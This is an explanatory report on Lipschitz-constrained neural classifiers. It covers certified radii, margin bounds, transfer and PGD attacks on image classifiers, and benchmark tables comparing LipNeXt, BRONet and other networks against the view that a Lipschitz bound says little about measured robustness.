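# Whether Lipschitz-constrained classifiers resist black-box transfer attacks and input noise better than conventionally trained models

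## Lipschitz constants, margins and kinds of perturbation

A Lipschitz-constrained classifier is a neural network whose output scores can change only by a limited amount for each unit of change in the input. Researchers build such networks mainly in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier wrong. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery of these examples to two groups that worked independently, one around Battista Biggio (2013) and one around Christian Szegedy (2014). Szegedy's group calculated an upper limit on how much each operation in a network could amplify a disturbance, and found that these limits were very high. This suggests designing networks to keep the amplification low. Experiments have to establish whether networks built this way resist random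 noise and attacks computed on another model better than ordinary networks do.

### The size of a disturbance

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, x. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. A perturbation, δ, is a list of changes added to x. Two measures of its size recur throughout the literature. The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the size of the largest single change.

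L∞ and L2 limits allow very different perturbations. With colour values between 0 and 1, an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets each of an image's 3,072 values change by up to eight steps on the usual 0–255 scale, and the L2 length of such a change can reach 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. An L2 limit of 0.5 allows a smaller total change, but all of it can fall on one colour value, which then moves by half its range. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without the norm and size of the perturbation.

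### The Lipschitz constant

The network turns x into a vector F(x) with one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. These are the raw scores, or logits, before the softmax step that converts them to probabilities. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio, over all pairs of inputs, of the change in the scores to the change in the input. In symbols, it is the smallest number for which

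‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂ for all x and x′.

If L is 5, moving the input by 0.1 changes the score vector by at most 0.5. The predicted label jumps from one class to another at a decision boundary, so no classifier that predicts more than one class can be Lipschitz in its labels. As Brau and colleagues point out, "Lipschitz classifier" always refers to the scores.

The local Lipschitz constant is the same ratio taken only over inputs near a given point. It cannot exceed L, and it may be much smaller where the function is flat. For a differentiable function with a single output, it equals the greatest length of the gradient in the neighbourhood, provided the neighbourhood is convex.

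Almost every standard feed-forward network has a finite L. Dot-product attention, the core operation of transformers, does not, because its sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows. Computing L exactly is NP-hard in general, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), so in practice people use a Lipschitz bound, a number they can prove is at least as large as L.

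The cheapest bound comes from the layers. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most 3, the pair together stretches them by at most 6. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a constant vector. The constant cancels when one compares two inputs, and the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector is its largest singular value, or spectral norm, ‖W‖₂. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers by zero and stretches nothing, so its constant is 1. For a network of K such layers this gives

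L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖W_K‖₂.

Multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives a bound of 1,024 for ten layers with a norm of 2 each, and a bound of 1 if each norm is 1. This bound can be far above the true Lipschitz constant because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next layer stretches most.

When a network adds the outputs of two branches, the constant of the result is at most the sum of the branches' constants. A residual block returns its input plus a correction, so its constant is at most 1 plus that of the correction. Batch normalisation rescales each channel to stabilise training. Once training is over, it multiplies each channel by a fixed number, and its constant is the largest of these multipliers.

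### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

The margin at an input is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. Together with a Lipschitz bound it yields a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably stays the same. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the version for the L2 norm:

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

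Here L may be the true constant or any upper bound on it; a larger bound only makes the radius smaller. The proof needs a few lines. Let y be the predicted class and j any other class. The gap between their scores, F_y − F_j, is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has +1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That second vector has length √2. When the input moves by δ, the score vector moves by at most L‖δ‖₂. An inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the gap can shrink by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. The argument applies to every rival class at once, which means that

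margin at x + δ ≥ margin at x − √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂,

and the right-hand side stays above zero as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than the margin divided by √2 · L. The factor √2 reflects the worst case, in which the winning score falls and the rival score rises by equal amounts.

In a small example network with two inputs, the first layer doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged. After a ReLU, the second layer leaves the first number unchanged and multiplies the second by 1.5. The layers' spectral norms are 2 and 1.5, so the product bound is 3. At the input (1.5, 1) the scores are 3 and 1.5, so the network predicts class one with a margin of 1.5. The certified radius is 1.5 / (1.414 × 3), about 0.35. This network is simple enough to calculate the exact values too. Its real Lipschitz constant is 2, which would certify a radius of 0.53, and the nearest point at which the two scores tie is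 (1.02, 1.36), at a distance of exactly 0.6. The certificate is conservative, partly because the product bound exceeds the real constant and partly because the constant describes the direction in which the scores change fastest anywhere in the input space, which need not be the direction of the boundary.

The same proof works for other norms with a different factor, if the Lipschitz constant is measured in the same norm. Luo and colleagues give the factor as 2^(1−1/p) for the p-norm, which is 2 for L∞. One can also convert an L2 radius to an L∞ radius. Changing each of d numbers by at most ε produces an L2 change of at most ε√d, so an L2 radius of r covers every L∞ change up to r/√d. In one experiment, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median L2 radius of 1.02 on images of 28 × 28 pixels, which converts to only 0.036 in L∞.

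A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. The usual summary figure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Experiments instead measure robust accuracy, the share that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. If the certificate is sound, an attack can lower robust accuracy to the certified accuracy at the same radius, but not below it.

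### Why a large margin alone means little

Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten increases both the margin and L tenfold but leaves every decision boundary where it was. This matters for ordinary training because the standard loss function, cross-entropy, rewards large margins and does not penalize a large L. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) makes the general point that raising the margin between scores does not necessarily move the decision boundary further from the input.

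Brau and colleagues compared a ResNet-56 (a common 56-layer residual network) without any Lipschitz control to a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They mapped each network's margin around a single CIFAR-10 image on a two-dimensional slice of input space. One axis followed the direction in which the margin falls fastest, and the other followed a random direction perpendicular to it. The ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 at the image but lost all of it within an L2 distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

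By the formula, a radius of 0.24 with L = 1 corresponds to a margin of about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet-56's. The ResNet-56 lost its margin at an average rate of roughly 145 per unit of distance, whereas the 1-Lipschitz network cannot lose margin faster than 1.41 per unit. The comparison understates the difference, because the ResNet-56 has been shown to fail at a distance of 0.07, while the 1-Lipschitz network is proven not to fail at any distance up to 0.24. However, the comparison uses only one image, chosen to illustrate a principle, and both distances are small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an L2 length of 0.24 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each value by about 1/255.

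Conversely, a network with L = 1 and tiny margins has valid certificates that are close to zero, so training has to enlarge the margin while holding L down. To do this, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz bound L at each training step and add √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, where c is a chosen distance. The true class then scores highest only if the certified radius exceeds c, so minimizing the loss also pushes the radius towards c and beyond. On a small convolutional network, this method raised the median certified radius from 0.012 under ordinary training to 1.02. As c grows very large, however, the best solution becomes a constant function, which is perfectly stable but useless as a classifier.

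### Three ways to control L

The oldest of the three approaches adds a penalty to the training loss. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) pushed each weight matrix towards orthogonality, the property of leaving all lengths unchanged. Their penalty grows with the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix, and if training drove it to zero, every singular value of W would equal 1. In practice it does not reach zero, because a full correction after every weight update would take too much computation and the method makes only a few corrective steps. Cisse and colleagues describe the resulting matrices as only approximately orthogonal, and Brau and colleagues conclude that the strict constraint on the Lipschitz constant is lost. A simpler penalty, the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms, also lowers L without fixing its value. One can compute the product of the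 spectral norms after training, but not choose it in advance. Networks of this type are Lipschitz-regularised, while the term Lipschitz-constrained is better kept for those whose construction or training guarantees a chosen bound.

A second approach changes the weights directly. Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its spectral norm, which sets the norm to 1, while clipping scales a matrix down only when its norm exceeds a ceiling. An older, cruder form of clipping limits each individual weight to a narrow range. In theory, this approach guarantees a bound on the Lipschitz constant, but whether a given program achieves it depends on three details.

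- Most programs estimate the spectral norm by power iteration, which multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose over and over until it lines up with the most stretched direction. The estimate approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, it divides by too small a number, the layer keeps a norm slightly above 1, and any certificate computed from the estimate is too generous. Methods that approach the norm from above avoid the problem.
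- A convolution applies one small kernel at many positions. Some programs reshape the kernel into a matrix and normalise that, but Tsuzuku and colleagues showed that the norm of the whole operation can exceed the norm of the reshaped kernel by a factor that depends on how often each input value is reused. For a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, the factor can reach 3 in every layer.
- Batch normalisation can multiply a channel by a large number immediately after the program has normalised the weights. In their experiments Tsuzuku and colleagues found that these layers cancelled the effect of Parseval training and of the spectral penalty, neither of which took them into account.

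The third approach builds layers that are 1-Lipschitz for any parameter values. The optimiser adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer applies a matrix computed from θ by a fixed formula, such as the matrix exponential of A = θ − θᵀ. Because Aᵀ = −A, the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. Other formulas produce orthogonal matrices with less computation, or only keep the singular values at or below 1. For convolutions, several methods first apply a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate small matrix multiplication at each frequency, and then constrain each of those matrices in the same way. A related family of methods instead changes the optimiser, so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. Designers often replace ReLU too, because it discards part of the signal and a network with no amplification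 cannot recover it. A common substitute, GroupSort, sorts the values within small groups, which preserves the vector's length.

Construction gives the firmest guarantee of the three, because a network is 1-Lipschitz if every layer is. Normalisation gives a guarantee when the program computes or overestimates the true norm of every layer, including batch normalisation. A penalty gives no guarantee in advance. Even a sound theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues report that researchers found exploitable flaws in the code of GloRo, a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, GloRo certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at an L2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial inputs existed within that distance.

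### Attacks, noise and the ordinary model

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can do neither and must use a transfer attack or a query attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on another model, the surrogate, and applies it unchanged to the target, hoping that it causes errors in both. In a query attack, the attacker sends altered inputs to the target and uses only its outputs, which may be full scores or just labels, to search for an input that the target misclassifies.

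The transfer rate measures how well the first route works. It is the share of successful attacks on the surrogate that also fool the target, counting only inputs that both models classify correctly before the attack. It differs from the target's error rate under attack because it excludes inputs on which the attack failed against the surrogate.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are standard gradient attacks. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves every input value by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. PGD takes many smaller steps to raise the loss, and after each one it brings the result back within the permitted L2 or L∞ distance from the original input. A white-box attacker computes the gradients on the target, while a transfer attacker computes them on the surrogate. This difference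 matters because a white-box attack can fail simply because the target's gradients are misleading, which is called gradient masking.

Random noise, unlike an attack, is not designed to change the classifier's output. The usual test adds an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every input value. At σ = 0.1, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 5.5, more than twenty times the certified radius of 0.24 in the example above. But a random direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the direction that leads quickly to a decision boundary. Small adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but, as Brau and colleagues observe, rarely occur by chance.

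In this report, a conventionally trained model is a network trained on clean data with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, without added noise, Lipschitz control or adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks generated against it as it learns. A model that uses batch normalisation or weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero, still counts as conventionally trained because neither technique aims at a particular Lipschitz bound.

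## The view that a Lipschitz bound protects against every small perturbation

The argument for a general benefit starts from the margin certificate, whose proof uses only the length of a perturbation δ. If that length is below the certified radius, the predicted label does not change, whether an attacker computes δ from the target's own gradients, computes it on a surrogate model, finds it through thousands of queries or draws it at random.

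A transfer attack is guaranteed to fail if its perturbation has L2 length at most ε, the target's certified radius at that input exceeds ε, and the value used for L is a true upper bound on the target's Lipschitz constant. This guarantee does not depend on the surrogate's architecture, training data or similarity to the target. Establishing that L is an upper bound requires sound mathematics and correct code. The certified radius varies between images, so a network can be provably safe at ε for one image and have no guarantee at ε for another.

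The guarantee also extends from tested images to future ones. Gouk and Hospedales (2020), in *Optimising Network Architectures for Provable Adversarial Robustness*, use a set of images held out from training. From each image's margin they subtract the most that a perturbation of size t could remove, then calculate the share of images with no margin left. With 95% confidence, the worst-case error rate on new images from the same source exceeds that share by at most √(ln 40 / 2n), where n is the number of held-out images. For 10,000 images this is about 1.4 percentage points. The bound covers every attack within size t, including those not yet invented. Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack doesn't provide this guarantee, since a better attack can lower it.

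### Training without an attack

Adversarial training searches for a harmful perturbation at every step, and the search may miss the worst one. Brau and colleagues point out that the loss it minimises is therefore a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Training can reduce this bound by making the network robust, but also by making it hard for that particular search to attack.

Lipschitz-based training can work from the other side. Gouk and Hospedales carried the margin inequality over to the loss. For any loss ℓ that falls as the margin grows,

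highest loss within distance t ≤ ℓ(margin − √2 · L · t)

in the L2 norm, with a corresponding factor for other norms. The right-hand side is a ceiling on the worst-case loss, and computing it takes one pass through the network and no search. A training procedure that lowers the ceiling lowers the worst case with it. The procedure has no attack step size, starting point or surrogate to which the model could adapt. It does commit the model to a norm and usually to a target distance, so one should not expect a network trained for L2 perturbations of 0.14 to be equally good at every other size and shape.

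Brau and colleagues report that defences without guarantees have repeatedly withstood known attacks, then done worse against stronger or better-tuned ones. A sound certificate is attractive because it holds against every attack within its certified radius, including attacks not yet developed.

### Beyond the certified radius

Gouk and Hospedales's inequality still holds when t exceeds the certified radius. The quantity in brackets is then negative, so a wrong class may win, but the inequality still limits its lead. For a network with L = 1 and a margin of 0.34, a perturbation of length 0.5 can give a rival class a lead of at most 0.37. Luo and colleagues show that the softmax step has a Lipschitz constant of ½, half the value often given in the literature, so the same perturbation can move this network's probability vector by at most 0.25.

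These are worst cases, and an attacker who cannot see the target may do much less damage. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much less. Close to an input x the target's loss is almost linear, so the change in loss is roughly the inner product of the perturbation with the loss gradient ∇ℓ(x). An inner product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which gives

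increase in the target's loss ≈ ‖δ‖₂ · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂ · cos θ.

Here θ is the angle between the transferred perturbation and the target's gradient. In the L2 case, the best single step against the surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient, so cos θ measures how closely the two models' gradients align. A white-box attacker uses the target itself as the surrogate, which makes cos θ equal to 1 and maximizes the increase.

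If an attacker transfers a perturbation of length 0.5 to a target with a gradient norm of 4, and the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient is 0.25, the loss rises by about 0.5. A white-box attack of the same length raises it by about 2. On a target with a gradient norm of 1 and the same alignment, the two increases drop to about 0.125 and 0.5.

The attacker chooses the length, and the angle depends on both models, but the target's designer has some control over the gradient. A Lipschitz bound limits it directly. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the true class. If the true class has probability p, that vector has a length of at most √2 · (1 − p). Passing it back through the network to the input multiplies its length by at most L, so

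‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂ ≤ √2 · L · (1 − p) ≤ √2 · L.

A smaller L therefore lowers the ceiling on the damage from any perturbation of a given length. It places no limit on cos θ.

Demontis and colleagues tested the decomposition on images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9. They trained strongly and weakly regularised versions of several kinds of classifier, including a small neural network with two hidden layers, trained with and without weight decay. In all five kinds that they could attack with gradients, the strongly regularised version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. For transfer attacks, they trained the surrogates on separate data. The more closely a surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer the transfer attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. Experiments on a detector of malicious Android applications gave broadly similar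 results. For deep networks, *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) likewise found that the size and cosine similarity of two models' Jacobians, the matrices of the gradients of all the scores, reliably predict whether attacks transfer between them.

This is stronger evidence for the formula than for Lipschitz constraints. The evidence that smaller gradients help came from white-box attacks, and the models were regularised with weight decay, or its equivalent in simpler models, without a chosen bound on L. Demontis and colleagues also warn that gradient sizes are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. Their weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model.

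The factor (1 − p) can make the linear estimate misleading. A conventionally trained network often assigns the true class a probability extremely close to 1, which makes its loss gradient tiny at the clean image even when L is huge. The linear estimate then predicts almost no damage. As the perturbation grows and confidence falls, the gradient can increase sharply, making the estimate useless. The Lipschitz bound does not have this weakness, because it limits the gradient at every point between the clean image and the perturbed one.

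Decision trees show that a small local gradient can be misleading. A tree's output is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero, but the output jumps at each threshold, so the tree has no finite Lipschitz constant. In the digit experiments, even small perturbations computed on other models fooled random forests, which are large collections of trees. Demontis and colleagues examined the trees and found one that checked whether a single pixel exceeded 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, and the answer changed from 9 to 8.

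A version of the argument in terms of the margin avoids the problem of confidence and also removes the approximation. For a network with Lipschitz constant at most L, the slope of the margin never exceeds √2 · L. Suppose that at every point on the straight line from x to x + δ, the cosine between the perturbation and the direction in which the margin falls fastest is at most c. Then

margin at x + δ ≥ margin at x − √2 · L · c · ‖δ‖₂,

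and the label survives whenever ‖δ‖₂ is below r/c, where r is the certified radius. With c = 1 this is the ordinary certificate. With c = 0.2, the network withstands perturbations up to five times its certified radius. Proponents can therefore argue that a certificate understates the protection against transfer attacks, since a perturbation made for another model will rarely point in exactly the worst direction for this one. The weak point is that nobody can prove a value of c in advance, because it depends on a surrogate that the defender has not seen. Constrained models might even have gradients that line up with one another unusually well, which would give an attacker with a constrained surrogate back some of the lost ground.

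### What current networks certify

The certificate's practical value depends on how many images have a useful radius, and in 2020 the radii were very small. That year, Gouk and Hospedales trained VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and computed upper bounds on its worst-case error. Without a Lipschitz penalty, the bound was 100% at an L2 distance of 1/255 (0.004). With their strongest penalty, it was 54% at 4/255 (0.016). A modified architecture that gave each class its own subnetwork lowered this to 49%, so they could guarantee about half of the predictions against perturbations of that size.

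Networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers have since made these radii many times larger. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best results on most of the standard tests. Its network multiplies the channels at each position by orthogonal matrices, and moves information between neighbouring positions by shifting some channels one place up, down, left or right. An ordinary convolution would mix neighbours more flexibly, but Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, with or without a change of sign. The activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged, so no layer increases the distance between two inputs.

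The closest competitor is BRONet, which Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. It keeps convolutions but makes most of them orthogonal by working in the frequency domain. Its first few layers are only Lipschitz-regularised, because the researchers found that looser control there helped training. Two older designs are useful for comparison: LiResNet, a residual network that relies on a Lipschitz penalty, and AOL, whose layers rescale their weights to become almost orthogonal. The table gives the CIFAR-10 percentages that Hu and colleagues collected. "Generated images" means that the training set included synthetic pictures from a diffusion model.

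| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 (0.14) | Certified at 72/255 (0.28) | Certified at 108/255 (0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
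| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |

At similar sizes, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher than BRONet's at the smallest radius and 3.4 points higher at the largest. Any difference between the two designs is much smaller than the drop in accuracy as the radius grows. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt loses 11.8 points between clean accuracy and a radius of 0.14, another 14.4 by 0.28 and another 15.5 by 0.42. If certified accuracy kept falling at that last rate, it would reach zero at a radius of about 0.8. The same crude extrapolation gives about 1.0 for the largest LipNeXt trained on generated images.

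Training can flatten this curve, but doing so lowers clean accuracy. AOL loses only about 7.5 points per step and, at a radius of 0.42, overtakes every other network in the table that used no generated images, but it starts from a clean accuracy of 71.6%. This tradeoff depends largely on the loss function. Brau and colleagues explain that raising the temperature, the number that divides the scores before the softmax, improves certified accuracy at large radii and reduces clean accuracy. A single certified accuracy is therefore of little use for judging a network without knowing the radius for which its designers tuned it.

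Clean and certified accuracy are both lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt classifies 57.4% of clean images correctly and certifies 44.1%, 31.9% and 22.2% at the three radii. BRONet classifies 54.3% correctly and certifies 40.2%, 29.1% and 20.3%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, LipNeXt falls from 45.5% clean accuracy to 18.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42, and BRONet falls from 41.2% to 12.1%.

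For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for two radii. The two-billion-parameter network for a radius of 0.14 reaches 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. The network for a radius of 1 reaches 41.0% and 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. The sevenfold increase in radius lowered LipNeXt's clean accuracy by 16 points and its certified accuracy by nearly half. At 0.14, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than the 40.7% of an 86-million-parameter BRONet, although LipNeXt is more than twenty times as large. BRONet was trained with generated images, and LipNeXt was not.

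The CIFAR-10 results also qualify the claim that Lipschitz training leaves nothing to overfit. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without extra data raised its clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 0.42 by 2.6. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting, in which a model is more robust on its training images than on new ones, and blame the small dataset. The model overfits to the images rather than to an attack. More data helps, though with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

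All these percentages assume that the layers are 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt's training program approximates the matrix exponential with a few terms of a series, which lets the matrices drift slightly away from orthogonality. The program corrects them after each full pass through the training data. It also computes in a 16-bit number format to save time. Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. This is a reason to check the certificates, though Brau and colleagues do not report a LipNeXt certificate that failed.

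Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing are the leading methods for L2 certification, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Smoothing runs an existing classifier on many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Brau and colleagues explain that averaging over noise of standard deviation σ makes a suitably transformed version of the vote share Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. Smoothing's certificate therefore relies on the same kind of inequality as a Lipschitz network's, but it holds only with high probability. Hu and colleagues put the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1% and the number of passes per image at thousands to tens of thousands, compared with one for a Lipschitz network.

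### Certified radii beside attack sizes

An L∞ attack of 8/255 is among the most common tests on CIFAR-10. Its maximum L2 length is 1.74, more than twelve times the usual certified radius of 36/255 and four times the largest radius in the table. FGSM perturbations come close to this maximum, falling short only where a colour value reaches the end of its range. The usual radius, about 0.14, covers an L∞ change of only 0.65/255, less than one step on the 0–255 scale, and the largest, 0.42, covers less than two steps.

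The gap is wider for larger images because of the square root in the conversion. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet, a perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 12.2, while the largest radius Hu and colleagues report for ImageNet is 1. The gap is smaller for L2 attacks. A length of 0.5, often used on CIFAR-10, is just above the radius in the table's last column.

Gouk and Hospedales's theorem allows certification directly in the L∞ norm, which avoids the conversion. However, their L∞ guarantees for convolutional networks on handwritten digits extend only to perturbations of 0.015, while attackers usually use 0.3. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers* credits the best certified L∞ results to a method that converts L2 guarantees from randomized smoothing, so the square-root penalty applies again.

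Adversarial training, by contrast, has produced high measured accuracy at these larger sizes. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, from a network trained on 300 million generated images, and that benchmark uses L∞ attacks of 8/255. The figure is not certified, and a stronger attack could reduce it. But no Lipschitz network in the table has a guarantee at that size either, so the robustness of both kinds of model at 8/255 has to be tested by experiment.

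A 1-Lipschitz network would need a margin of 2.46 for the certificate alone to cover a perturbation of L2 length 1.74. Under the alignment argument, a margin of 0.5 would be enough if the cosine never exceeded 0.2 along the path. That margin corresponds to a certified radius of 0.35. LipNeXt certifies between 43% and 59% of CIFAR-10 images at the radii on either side of 0.35 in the table, so it could keep roughly half of its predictions under such an attack. At a cosine of 0.5, the required radius rises to 0.87, which is larger than any in the table. A Lipschitz-constrained network's resistance to a transfer attack of ordinary strength therefore depends heavily on an angle that the Lipschitz constant does not control.

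## The view that a Lipschitz bound says little about measured robustness

Sceptics can accept the inequalities behind the certificate and still doubt that a Lipschitz bound helps predict which of two networks will better withstand an attack. Their simplest objection is that L, like the margin, depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all the scores by 100 divides L by 100, but the same perturbations still fool the classifier and the certified radius does not change.

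Even the fragile ResNet-56 described earlier could be made 1-Lipschitz by dividing its scores by its Lipschitz constant L. The rate at which it lost its margin implies that L is at least 103, so the division would shrink the margin from 10.2 to less than 0.1, and the same tiny perturbation would still change the prediction.

### Fragile classifiers with L = 1

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) showed in *Pay attention to your loss* that a Lipschitz constant of 1 places almost no restriction on a classifier's decisions. Any boundary between two classes can be represented by a function f(x) that gives the distance from x to the boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. Moving x by a distance d changes f(x) by at most d, so f is 1-Lipschitz however intricate the boundary is. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce such a function for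 a Koch snowflake, a jagged, almost fractal curve, and proved a similar result for more than two classes.

They present this as a defence of 1-Lipschitz networks, against the belief that the constraint limits what a network can classify. But it supports the sceptics' view equally well. If 1-Lipschitz functions can reproduce any boundary, they can reproduce fragile ones too, so knowing that L = 1 does not rule out a fragile classifier.

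An experiment with random labels shows the same thing in trained networks. Béthune and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-100 with a random one, so that a network could only memorise the training images. They then trained the same small architecture with two different losses. Both networks ended with a Lipschitz bound of 1.002 and fitted at least 99.8% of the labels. With cross-entropy, 38% of the training images were provably robust at an L2 distance of 0.14, compared with 91% with a loss that explicitly rewards a margin. On new images, both networks performed at chance and had no robust accuracy. Random labels are an artificial task, but the bound and the architecture were the same, so only the loss and its settings can explain the gap in provable robustness on the training images.

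### How the loss sets the margin

The reply to the scaling objection is that L matters once training begins. An unconstrained network can enlarge its scores to lower its cross-entropy loss on images it already classifies correctly, without moving any boundary. Béthune and colleagues proved that if such a network's training loss approaches zero, its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. In their MNIST experiment, the largest spectral norm in a convolutional network grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. A network with a fixed L can enlarge its scores only so far, after which training has to move the boundary away from the images to reduce the loss further.

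How strongly training pushes the boundary depends on a number τ in the loss. For two classes, with label y equal to 1 or −1 and a single score f(x), the loss is

log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x))).

Béthune and colleagues call τ the temperature, but it multiplies the scores, so a large τ corresponds to a low temperature in the usual convention. The loss depends only on the product of τ and f. Training a 1-Lipschitz network with τ = 8 is therefore the same problem as training an 8-Lipschitz network with τ = 1, so describing a network as 1-Lipschitz is incomplete without the value of τ.

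If the network classifies one image correctly by a margin of 0.1 and another incorrectly by the same margin, the loss is steeper for the misclassified image by a factor of exp(0.1τ). At τ = 1 this factor is about 1.1, so training puts almost as much weight on widening margins that are already positive as on correcting errors. At τ = 64 the factor is about 600, and training concentrates on the errors.

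Other losses have similar controls. The hinge loss, max(0, m − y · f(x)), is zero once the margin reaches a chosen value m. The HKR loss adds a term that rewards a larger margin on every image, and a parameter α weights the hinge part. With α = 0, training maximises the average margin regardless of accuracy. Béthune and colleagues proved that for some pairs of classes with no overlap, every network that is optimal by this measure misclassifies almost half the inputs. A small 1-Lipschitz network tuned for accuracy instead reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10.

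They also trained one small convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10 with six values of τ, without the usual data augmentation, and attacked each network with PGD in the L2 norm. All six networks satisfy the same Lipschitz constraint. The table gives percentages of images.

| τ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 (0.14) | Under PGD at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 (0.42) | Under PGD at 108/255 |
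|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 52.5 | 2.0 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 53.5 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 48.2 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 43.4 | 30.4 | 36.9 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |

These figures are some of the best evidence for the sceptics. At a radius of 0.42, the network with τ = 0.5 has the highest certified accuracy but ranks fifth out of six under attack. The network with τ = 8 has almost no certified accuracy at that radius, yet under PGD it classifies more images correctly than the two networks with the smallest τ.

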